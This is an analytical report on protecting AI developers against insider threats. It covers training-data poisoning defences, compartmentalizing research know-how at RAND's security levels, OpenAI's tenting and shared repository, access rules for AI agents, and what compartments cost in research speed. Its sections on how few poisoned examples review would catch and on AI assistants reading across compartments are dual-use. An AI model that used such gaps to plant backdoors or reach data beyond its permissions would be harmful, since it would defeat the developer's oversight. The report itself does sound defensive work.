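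A training program needs to read all the data, but the engineer who starts it usually doesn't. The engineer can submit a list of approved datasets and proportions, and the program can fetch them under its own account. Researchers who need to find out why a run went wrong can get temporary access to the relevant examples. Data can also be kept in separate stores, so that most staff can read public web text, only staff on the relevant project can read human-written examples, and only a few people can read users' conversations.

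### Separating writers, reviewers and administrators

Banks have long required that the clerk who enters a large payment can't also approve it. The same rule, called separation of duties, would divide work on training data roughly like this:

| Role | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Submit new examples or changes | Approve them, or alter approved data |
| Reviewer | Read submissions, and approve or reject them | Edit what they approve |
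| Storage administrator | Keep the files available and backed up | Change a file without detection |
| Training engineer | Choose approved datasets for a run | Add data that nobody has approved |

The computer system has to enforce these limits, as the second change to Grok's instructions showed. The rule should also cover filters and scoring programs, because an insider who changes one scoring program can affect every attempt the model makes at thousands of tasks without changing any training examples.

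Human review is less likely to catch tampering in a larger dataset. Suppose someone has hidden 250 bad examples among 100,000, and a reviewer reads 1 percent of them at random. The sample has a 92 percent chance of including at least one bad example, but if the reviewer recognizes only one in twenty of the bad examples, the chance of catching any falls to about 12 percent. A pretraining dataset of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, and someone who read 10,000 of them would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned documents. Human review is therefore practical for expert-written examples, but screening web text depends mostly on automated tools.

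A developer could also cap how many examples from any one person go into a model. This would force a saboteur to recruit accomplices or open several accounts. The right cap is hard to determine because the number of examples required to plant a backdoor probably depends on the behavior it triggers and the stage of training.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues addresses part of this problem. It would have developers hold all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated screening clears it. People would review at least a sample of the flagged data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they ask developers to invest in screening research.

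The draft's staging rule applies to data from outside, so an employee who writes or edits examples on an internal system could bypass it. The draft also has a rule for two-person approval, but it focuses on the models and their encryption keys, and each organization decides what else to include. To protect against its own staff, a developer would need to send internal contributions through the same checks and add changes to training data to the list of actions that require two-person approval.

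### Signed records and repeated training runs

A signed record of origin can reveal whether someone has altered data after a reviewer approved it. When the reviewer approves a file, a program computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The reviewer then uses a secret key to sign a record containing the hash, the writer's name, the source and the date. Before training starts, the program computes the hash again and rejects any file that doesn't match its signed record.

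A storage administrator could still damage the file, but could not make the altered version pass the signature check without the reviewer's key. If a developer later learns that a contractor was working for someone else, it can use the records to find every example the contractor supplied and every model trained on them. It can then go back to an older copy of the data, although retraining a large model may cost tens of millions of dollars. A signature proves only who approved a file, so a file containing a poisoned example that the reviewer missed would still pass the check.

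Staff can also tamper with the training process after the data has been approved, as allegedly happened at ByteDance. One check is to make training runs reproducible. The developer records the code, the data, the order in which the data was used and any random choices, so that a separate team can repeat the run and compare the results.

Repeating a whole training run would double the computation, but the team can repeat parts of it. Suppose the developer saves the weights at regular intervals that divide the run into 1,000 segments, and the team repeats 20 segments chosen at random, which takes about 2 percent of the original computation. The team has about an 88 percent chance of repeating at least one altered segment if a saboteur interfered with 100 of them, but only a 2 percent chance if the saboteur interfered with one.

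The comparison is also inexact, because chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different weights. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows training, or accept small differences, which might hide minor tampering. Repeating the run would also reproduce any backdoor in the approved data.

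## Can research know-how be compartmentalized?

A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and let each contractor see only their own batch of training data. It has less control over know-how, because the people who build models have to know the methods they use. Compartments can still keep one team's methods from the rest of the company, and from a thief who gets in through another part of it.

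### Why controls on files don't stop know-how

Suppose a researcher writes out a training recipe, the combination of techniques and settings a team uses to train a model, in 1,000 words. That is about 6 kilobytes of text. Under the strictest egress limit among RAND's examples, 400 kilobytes per hour, a thief would need 570 years to copy 2 terabytes of weights but less than a minute to copy the recipe. The researcher could read it aloud over the phone in about seven minutes.

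Some know-how is knowing what doesn't work. A rival who learns that an expensive idea failed can skip the experiments. A former colleague could pass that on by saying "we tried it and gave up."

Researchers also write a great deal to one another. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw discussions among researchers and other employees, but not the company's code. The messages contained details of OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2024) reported that the company told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly. The hacker came from outside, but an employee with wide access to the same system could have read the messages without breaking in.

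People take know-how with them when they leave. Suppose 60 people know a recipe, 15 percent of them leave each year, and the company replaces them. If the recipe stays valuable for two years, about 18 former employees will know it by then. If the company had told only 12 people, the number would be about four.

A company can take back a departing researcher's laptop and close their accounts, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law to protect what they remember. California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that many former employees may not recognize that what they know is proprietary. Someone who has set up training runs the same way for three years may think everyone does it like that.

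A developer rarely has to keep a method secret forever, because other researchers may discover it independently or find a better one. Some advantages last only weeks. A developer can therefore save its strictest compartments for methods that would help many rivals and that nobody else is likely to find soon.

### RAND's study and its limits

RAND published Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study on July 20, 2026. For the study, the team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with ten experts attending and ten more who contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for past cases.

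The study lists 44 ways to steal know-how, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Most of the six additions involve watching or listening to people, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder on a train or asking friendly questions at a conference dinner. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the methods, such as exploiting an exposed password or a badly set permission, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the thief's skill.

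There are five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and each level above the first includes everything in the one below. A developer might choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its know-how if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. The study doesn't recommend a level or specify which know-how deserves protection.

All of this rests on expert judgment. The team did not test the measures, for instance by having someone try to steal a recipe from a company at ISL2 and then from one at ISL3. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the team converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it would be easy.

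The participants also came mostly from security. The study lists four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in espionage using human sources, but only one in AI research, so it had little input from people who would have to work under the rules. The experts largely agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels, but they disagreed about how much lost productivity the higher levels are worth.

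### One request at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary AI company. Its training team has a recipe that needs much less computation than competitors' methods, saving hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr. Chen works on another team, which is deciding what training data to prioritize. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

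| Protection | What Chen receives | What a thief with her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments or basic security | The full recipe, in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, from the training team's files | The full recipe and other teams' know-how |
| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | The summary and her own team's material |
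| ISL3 | A summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, sent through a logged channel | The same as at ISL2, with an alert if the thief requests material from many teams |
| ISL4 | A similar summary, with a hidden mark unique to her copy | The same material, but harder to copy out and easier to trace |
| ISL5 | A similar summary, carried on a drive between secure buildings | The same material, but only from inside her own secure building |

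ISL1 is ordinary good security, with managed devices, two-factor login and logs. It helps keep strangers out, but any employee can open any team's files, so a thief needs only one employee's account, from any team.

At ISL2, the training team's files are closed to Chen by default, so she asks her manager. The manager asks the head of the training team, who sends only what Chen needs. But this relies on the team head's judgment, and someone in a hurry might find it easier to send the whole document.

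ISL3 formalizes the arrangement by giving the training team's compartment the codeword ALPINE and Chen's the codeword SUMMIT. Each compartment has its own access list and confidentiality agreement, much as in a classified program. A member of ALPINE writes the summary, and the person responsible for the compartment authorizes its release. The system records the transfer and raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. Staff can't use their own devices for this research, and USB drives are banned with few exceptions.

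At ISL4, two people in ALPINE have to approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even someone who controls every SUMMIT server can't read ALPINE's files. If Chen writes a document based on the summary, her computer labels it and restricts where she can send it. The company may also give different people slightly different versions of a recipe, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Staff need approval for some foreign travel, and guards may check their bags when they leave.

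At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through an office whose staff can't see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and the company moves it on a drive under two-person control. Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and the company may require some people to live on site.

The thief with Chen's account loses the most at ISL2, because that is where the company stops giving Chen the full recipe. At higher levels Chen receives much the same information, but the boundary is harder for a careless manager, a dishonest administrator or a capable hacker to get around. A developer can therefore get a good deal of protection from a habit that takes little effort, provided that busy staff keep to it.

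The example may make compartments look somewhat better than they are in practice, because it assumes that a summary is enough for Chen's work. If she needs a detail that the training team didn't think to include, she will have to ask again, and enough answers might let her or a thief work out part of the recipe.

The thief would also have done better to target an ALPINE researcher, whose account would give them the full recipe at ISL3. Even at ISL5, a dishonest ALPINE researcher could still memorize the recipe. Klaus Fuchs similarly gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb once he was helping to develop it.

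### "Tents" at OpenAI

OpenAI already has something like ISL3, at least for some projects. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. Under a practice called "information tenting," employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a particular incident.

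The best-known tent covered OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering and developed under the codename Strawberry. Staff had to be formally "read in" before they could see or discuss such a project, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. In shared office space, people on Strawberry could talk about it only with others who had been cleared.

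Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." If that is accurate, the early tents had no way for someone inside a project to prepare a limited answer for someone outside it, the arrangement that helps Chen from ISL2 upward. A colleague who needed one fact would have had to join the project or go without. OpenAI has since refined the system but hasn't publicly explained how it now handles such requests.

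The company also divides its internal messaging. Gizmodo reported that Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer on its coding product Codex, described separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions. This separation would limit what a hacker could read with one employee's account.

Developers are also dividing their buildings. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices as "tented spaces" with turnstiles, according to another Financial Times report summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab, which develops its most advanced AI, in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

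A closed building does little to stop someone whom a foreign state has helped get a job inside it. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff.

### OpenAI's shared code repository

OpenAI's tents may have left many project details exposed, because most of the company's code was in the shared repository, or monorepo, that staff had warned about. Reuters' five sources said in the article AsiaOne carried that anyone who could open the code could see the details behind many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It isn't publicly known how much of Strawberry's code was there. If much of it was, the ban on discussing the project would have done little to stop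 a curious engineer from learning how it worked.

The same people said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. One of them and the company both said that OpenAI had since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain all its code, critical details of its models, or the weights.

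Both accounts could be true, because a company can keep most of its code in one place and its most valuable methods somewhere else. Whether this protects know-how depends on how much an engineer could infer from the shared code, and neither side has published enough to judge that.

OpenAI's recent actions suggest that it saw a problem. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Sottiaux has also taken charge of an effort to secure internal systems. Those engineers could build finer divisions between projects, but outsiders can't tell from the size of the reassignment whether they have done so.

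The reassignment came soon after outsiders had reached the repository. In July 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account that was connected to a coding agent, an AI program that can read and change code. They reached the repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery, according to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after they reported it.

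GitHub's permissions would not have divided the repository between projects, because anyone who can read a repository can read every folder in it. A company can require a folder's owners to approve changes, which protects against tampering but not copying. To keep a project's code from other engineers, the company has to put it in a separate repository that they can't open. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that code with "genuinely different security or trust boundaries" may not belong in the same repository.

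### How AI assistants can undo compartments

The repository's size may once have given OpenAI some protection. According to Reuters' sources, it was so dense and complicated that a thief might have needed a long time to find anything useful, but AI agents can now search that much material. An agent can also explain unfamiliar code, so a thief needs less expertise than before.

The risk is greater when an assistant can read files that its user can't. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant in effect bypasses the access rules. Suppose ALPINE's files are closed to Chen but open to the company's AI assistant. She asks it how to choose the mix of training data, and its answer includes settings from ALPINE's recipe. Nobody approved the transfer, and Chen may not realize where the settings came from.

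An assistant like this could cancel the benefit of dividing the company. Suppose 2,000 people work in ten equal compartments, and each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of stealing in a given year. If a thief can reach only their own compartment, the expected share of the material exposed each year is 3.9 percent. If everyone can use an assistant that reads every compartment, and a thief can get everything out through it, the share rises to 33 percent, the same as with no compartments.

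The problem extends beyond research. In the criminal case over the recorder at OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.

An assistant trained on the company's code may reproduce part of ALPINE's recipe from its weights without opening any file, so file permission checks can't prevent this. From ISL2 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers to review any use of sensitive know-how as training data and to keep the resulting models within the same security boundary.

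Agents that carry out research may need even wider access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that models used inside AI companies often have access to private code and training systems, and that models meant to automate research will need extensive access to run experiments. A developer that gives one agent access to every team's work creates an account that can reach across compartments, much like a systems administrator's.

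### Access rules for assistants and agents

The most basic rule is that an assistant can read only what the person using it can read. An agent usually needs less than that, because it has a particular task. If *U* is the set of files the user can open and *T* is the set the task requires, the agent should be able to open only the files in both:

*U* ∩ *T*

Suppose an employee can open 5,000 files and asks an AI agent to repair a program that uses 30 of them. If the company limits the agent to those 30, a thief who takes control of it during the task can't use it to read the other 4,970. But someone or something has to decide which files the task requires, and the agent should have to request any other file it needs.

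A shared chat channel needs a stricter rule. Everyone in it can read the assistant's answer, so the assistant should use only files that every member can open. In a channel with people from both ALPINE and SUMMIT, that might leave little except general company documents.

The rules also have to cover what an agent writes. Under the Bell-LaPadula model's "no write down" rule, a program that has opened an ALPINE file can't save its work where people outside ALPINE can read it. If someone belongs to both ALPINE and SUMMIT, their agent should start a new session, with no memory of the first, before it moves from ALPINE to SUMMIT. Saved conversations and search indexes need the same labels as the files they draw on, since they may contain whole passages from those files.

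A developer that trains an assistant on company material can either use only text that every user is allowed to read or train a separate version for each compartment. The first option makes the assistant less useful for secret projects, and the second costs more. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would forbid people who work with sensitive know-how from using coding assistants that send material to an outside vendor. A leading AI developer can probably follow that rule more easily than most companies because it can run its own model inside the compartment.

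An agent also needs a credential, such as a login or key, and Avakian advised security teams to start there. They should find out which credentials each agent uses and what those credentials can open. An agent that uses an employee's login may be able to reach everything the employee can, and the logs may not show which of the two opened a file. It is safer to give the agent its own identity, with read-only permission if that is all it needs. The permission should expire soon. GitHub's temporary keys for connected apps last an hour, according to Plumb.

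Outsiders can't currently tell how many people or agents at a developer have this kind of access. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers give regulators confidential reports on their access controls, including how many people have each level of access to internal models. A useful report would also count agents, because an agent may keep its permissions after the employee who set it up has moved to another team.

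Even an agent that opens only the files its user is allowed to read could reveal more than the company intended. Each of 200 files might be harmless alone, but together they might be enough to reconstruct a recipe that none of them contains. An employee could do the same by hand, but much more slowly. The company could limit how many files an agent reads in one session or have someone review unusually broad searches, but an honest engineer tracing a fault through the whole codebase would trigger the same controls as a thief.

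## How much does compartmentalization slow research?

No AI developer has published a measurement of how much compartmentalization slows its research. The best evidence comes from wartime scientists' recollections, an inquiry into an intelligence failure, and three economic studies of barriers between researchers. It suggests that compartmentalization does slow research, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on how easily people can get information across a boundary when they turn out to need it.

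### How compartments cost time

Compartments can make people repeat work. If one team spends two weeks learning that a training method fails and can't tell anyone, another team may spend just as much time and computing on the same method. Only someone who can see both teams' notes would notice the waste.

Mistakes also go unnoticed for longer when fewer people see the work. If each reader of a design document has a 5 percent chance of spotting a particular error, the chance that at least one reader spots it is about 87 percent with 40 readers but about 23 percent with five.

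Some good ideas come from combining two others. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. If a company divides the ideas equally among ten compartments and nobody has access to more than one compartment, only 450 of those pairs have both ideas where the same person can see them. Most pairs are worthless, and a sensible company would put related ideas in the same compartment, so it would lose much less than 91 percent of the value. But it can't know in advance which of the separated pairs would have been valuable.

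The time researchers spend waiting for information is easier to see. In RAND's example, Dr. Chen could ask about the training recipe and get an answer in one chat message at a company without compartments, but at ISL5 her request has to pass through several people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long this would take. If each question took three days and Chen had two follow-ups, she would wait nine days in total.

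Strict secrecy also makes hiring harder. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit some know-how to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many researchers American developers now employ. Even at ISL4, the company reviews papers and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work. A researcher who can't publish has less to show the next employer and may prefer a rival with looser rules.

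### Szilard, Groves and Feynman

Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was one of the Manhattan Project's most persistent critics. He told Congress in 1945 that scientists should have realized about 18 months earlier that they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. He said they had not put the facts together because the facts were in different compartments.

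Szilard's complaint has some support. By the summer of 1941, British scientists had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and had sent their findings to Washington. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited in August, he learned that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to its members. The committee lost time because of one official's caution rather than a system of compartments. This also happened a year before General Groves took charge, so most of the delay Szilard described can't be blamed on Groves's rules.

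Szilard supported secrecy in some cases. In 1940 he pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements that showed pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was less pure than they thought, got a discouraging result, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this held the Germans back. Still, Fermi's figures might have exposed their error, so secrecy can slow a rival's research in the same way that compartmentalization slows research at home.

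Groves argued in his memoirs that compartments made the Manhattan Project more efficient because they made people "stick to their knitting." He thought the project existed to build a weapon, and that scientists who could look into everything would use its time to satisfy their curiosity. He had a point, since reading about other teams' work takes time, and much of it never proves useful.

But Groves also regretted a missed chance to combine two enrichment methods. While the Army built its uranium plants, the Navy separately developed thermal diffusion, a simple process that enriched uranium only slightly. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned how far the Navy had got and suggested feeding its product into the Army's plants. Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant within weeks, and later said that the project should have considered this much sooner. He had known about the Navy's work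 since 1942, so the information had already reached the top, but nobody who knew about both methods had seen how they fitted together.

The physicist Richard Feynman described a large gain from openness at Los Alamos, where he took over a group that did calculations on IBM punched-card machines. The Army had staffed the group with technically gifted young soldiers without telling them what the calculations were for. Feynman got permission to tell them. By his count, the group solved three problems in the nine months before he told them and nine in the three months after, a ninefold increase in its rate.

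Knowing the purpose probably doesn't explain all of the gain. The group also had a new leader and learned to run several problems through the machines at once. Feynman's account also comes from a lecture he gave some thirty years later. He believed the soldiers invented better methods because they finally understood what they were doing. If he was even partly right, the gain came with very little loss of security, because the soldiers needed to know the purpose of their work but not how to build the bomb.

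### The 9/11 Commission's case for wider sharing

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report made the strongest official argument against need-to-know. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa and that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. FBI agents were still looking for the two men when they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

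The 9/11 Commission objected that need-to-know requires someone to judge in advance who will need a piece of information. An FBI agent can't ask for a report without knowing that it exists, and the CIA officer who holds it may not know that the agent would find it useful. The commission also pointed out that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, and it wanted to replace need-to-know with a "need-to-share" culture.

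This argument applies well to research, where the most valuable use of a result is often one its discoverer did not expect. But the commission studied a failure after the fact, when the two important reports were easier to pick out than they had been among the thousands officials received at the time. Wider sharing also increased the risk of leaks. Less than six years after the commission reported, Chelsea Manning copied the State Department's cables from a network that hundreds of thousands of people could use.

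The commission had proposed that agencies write each report first in its most shareable form and let readers request the details under access rules. This was more careful than opening every database to everyone. Patrick Kennedy's idea of a searchable index of cables was similar, and so is the summary that Chen receives at ISL2 and above.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had moved toward openness within a single organization decades earlier. According to the blog siginthistorian (2022), its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park had many compartments, and the postwar agency replaced most of them with vetting. Staff could then share what they knew with each other, though not everyone had access to everything, and outsiders still saw GCHQ's reports only under strict rules. According to the blog, this change produced more of the intelligence that ministries wanted. However, vetting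 did not stop Geoffrey Prime, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working at GCHQ in the 1970s.

### Patents, genes and mice

Economists can sometimes measure the effect of a barrier when it was removed on a known date. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the United States Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945, so secrecy might have lasted years for an inventor who applied in 1940 but only a few months for one who applied in 1945.

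Gross compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, then checked whether the difference changed between early and late applications. At firms without government contracts for war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, which had been kept secret longer. The gap appeared mainly among citing patents filed three or four years afterward and then faded, so longer secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work but not permanently prevented it.

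Some other effects lasted longer. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it again, even in the late 1950s. Small firms and those without government contracts accounted for most of this drop. It isn't fully clear from the data whether firms stopped inventing in the field or only stopped filing patents. The orders did seem to keep the inventions secret, since new technical words from the titles of secret patents didn't become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945.

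*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) examines a much weaker barrier. Between 2001 and 2003, the company Celera controlled commercial use of 1,682 human genes that it had sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for noncommercial research. A company had to negotiate a license to sell a product based on one of the genes, even though everyone knew the gene would become free within two years.

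By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per non-Celera gene sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first. Williams therefore also tracked the same genes before and after they became free, and compared those freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003. She estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Scientists' knowledge of the genes freed in 2003 stayed roughly a year behind their knowledge of those freed in 2002.

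*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied research on genetically engineered mice. DuPont held rights to two techniques for making the mice and restricted how academics could use the resulting animals, until agreements with the US National Institutes of Health removed most of the restrictions in the late 1990s. The paper tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that each described a mouse. About a tenth of these involved DuPont's techniques, and the rest served as a comparison group.

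Williams, citing an early version of the study, reports that citations to the papers on the newly available mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to the others. Most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before, and their papers covered subjects that nobody had previously linked to it. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice.

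All three studies share a weakness in that they measure where research went but not how much there was in total. A biologist put off by Celera's license may have studied another gene instead, perhaps one that was nearly as useful. If so, the loss to medicine as a whole was smaller than 20 to 30 percent. An AI researcher who can't see one team's method might likewise make good progress on something else.

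### Do these results apply within one organization?

None of these studies examined barriers between colleagues. Gross comes closest, by counting citations from a firm's own later patents separately from citations by everyone else. Secrecy reduced only the citations by others. A company that had to keep an invention secret could still build on it, presumably because its own engineers knew about it. Compartments would remove some of that advantage, so Gross's result is a reason to expect them to slow research, but it doesn't show by how much.

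A barrier within a company may do less damage, because colleagues don't have to bargain over a license and a manager who sees that two teams need to talk can tell them to. Gross found no detectable effect on patents from firms with war research contracts. Those firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to others who needed it, especially military suppliers, much as Chen can ask for a summary. But they also had the government as a customer, so permission to share may not explain the result.

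On the other hand, Celera's customers knew exactly which genes they were missing, while an engineer outside a compartment may not know that it contains anything relevant and so never ask for access. Colleagues are also the people most likely to use an idea, since they have the same chips, code and goals. A two-month delay in AI may matter more than a two-year delay in genetics, because some AI techniques are out of date within two months.

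In the mouse study, much of the benefit of access came from newcomers with unexpected uses. A manager drawing up an access list would include the people already working on a problem and leave out those newcomers, because nobody could yet say why they needed to know.

Williams's figure of 20 to 30 percent does not directly apply to an AI developer. But the studies strongly suggest that compartmentalization slows research to some degree, because even a temporary license on data that anyone could read discouraged researchers.

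### What people at AI developers expect

RAND's experts expect the burden on research to rise steeply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice that adds little burden to daily work. They say people begin to notice the constraints at ISL3, though they think defense contractors already live with similar ones. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a developer operates. At ISL5, the rules allow no exceptions even when a system is down, and moving to another top-level compartment may require a waiting period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in two such compartments especially difficult because AI researchers often have to combine methods from several areas.

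The experts disagreed most about whether the higher levels of security were worth the expense at a particular company. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. Several cybersecurity specialists also doubted the value of shielded and soundproofed rooms, which most of the participants from intelligence thought essential for defending against a state.

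Rules for protecting weights can slow researchers too. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires code to pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs on any machine with direct access to the most sensitive weights. A researcher who wants to try a three-line change would have to wait for that. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch on its protections within six months of deciding to. A developer could then build the facilities early but put off most of the daily inconvenience until it thought the threat justified it.

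Former OpenAI staff have described the same conflict at the company. According to the Reuters article on AsiaOne, some employees who raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

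These comments are evidence of what managers fear, and managers could be wrong in either direction. They notice a delayed project at once but may never hear about a method that a former employee took to a rival.

A developer could measure part of the slowdown fairly easily. It could record how long each request between compartments takes, and ask a few people with access to everything to count how often two teams ran the same experiment. It could also introduce compartments in some teams several months before others and compare their progress. These methods would not identify the ideas people missed because they couldn't talk to colleagues in other compartments.

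### When do compartments pay for themselves?

Even without measuring the slowdown, a developer can work out how much of it to accept. Suppose a serious leak of know-how would shorten its lead over competitors by three months, and compartments would cut the chance of such a leak from 30 percent a year to 5 percent. Compartments would then preserve an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 months of lead a year. Slowing research by 6.25 percent would also lose 0.75 months a year, so compartments are worthwhile only if they slow research by less than that.

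If *L* is the number of months a leak would cost, *p*₀ the yearly chance of a leak without compartments, and *p*₁ the chance with them, the break-even slowdown is:

*L* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / 12

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time:

| Assumption | Months saved per year | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A leak costs 3 months; chance falls from 30% to 5% | 0.75 | 6.25% |
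| A leak costs only 1 month | 0.25 | 2.1% |
| A leak costs 6 months | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| The chance without compartments is 10% | 0.15 | 1.25% |
| The chance without compartments is 60% | 1.65 | 13.75% |
| Compartments cut the chance only to 20% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Compartments prevent every leak | 0.9 | 7.5% |

The last row implies that reducing the chance of a leak from 5 percent to zero saves only another 0.15 months a year, or four to five days. If fairly light compartments already achieve 5 percent, stricter ones are worthwhile only if they slow research by less than a further 1.25 percent. ISL5 would almost certainly slow it by more than that. It makes sense only for a developer that expects a state to get through the lighter measures, or one for which a leak would be much worse than losing three months.

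The chance of a leak is the hardest input to estimate. For a company with 2,000 staff, it ranges from about 0.07 percent a year, at a rate near the known espionage rate, to 33 percent, at the assumed rate of 1 in 5,000. At 0.07 percent, even perfect compartments would save the company only about an hour and a half a year on average.

However, compartments may only reduce how much a thief can take, without making a leak less likely. In the earlier example with 200 administrators, ten compartments cut the expected share exposed each year from 33 percent to 7.7 percent. If the damage is proportional to the share exposed and losing everything would set research back three months, the break-even slowdown is 6.3 percent. Without any such administrators, it rises to 7.3 percent.

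A developer can also avoid slowing everyone by limiting strict compartments to some of its researchers. Suppose the compartments cover a fifth of researchers, slow those people by 10 percent, and prevent four fifths of the loss that company-wide compartments would prevent. The compartments would then save 0.6 months a year, enough to justify a 5 percent slowdown, but would slow the company by only about 2 percent. This assumes that the other teams don't have to wait for the slower ones, which may be false if the protected team builds something that everyone uses.

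Losing three months of lead to slower research can also differ from losing it to theft. A developer that slows down loses ground to all its competitors, whereas a stolen method helps only those who obtain it. If the thief sells the method to a company that is two years behind, the developer's closest rival gains nothing, but a government worried about that company's country might still consider the theft serious. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the public if the stolen know-how helps someone build a dangerous system, so a developer that considers only its own lead will probably choose weaker protection than the public would want.

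### If AI does more of the research

Automation could increase the share of research time lost to compartmentalization. Suppose an experiment takes ten days and the researcher then waits one day for approval to use another team's result. Waiting takes up about 9 percent of the total time. If AI agents finish the experiment in two days and a person still takes a day to approve the request, waiting takes up a third of the total time.

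A leak may also reduce a developer's lead by less time, because rivals with their own AI researchers could rediscover a secret method sooner. If they needed six weeks instead of three months, the break-even slowdown in the first example would fall by half, to about 3.1 percent.

Other effects could reduce the slowdown. An AI reviewer could prepare Chen's summary in seconds, but a person would still have to decide how far to trust the reviewer with the recipe. An AI system that could read every compartment might warn a team that someone had already tried its experiment, without saying who or how. Each warning would reveal little, but a thief who asked thousands of questions could work out much of what the company was researching.

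Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. In the draft, AI models run their experiments in confined areas of the protected network, outside the weight enclaves. This might let the models test many ideas without separate approval for each, if the experiments don't need the weights.

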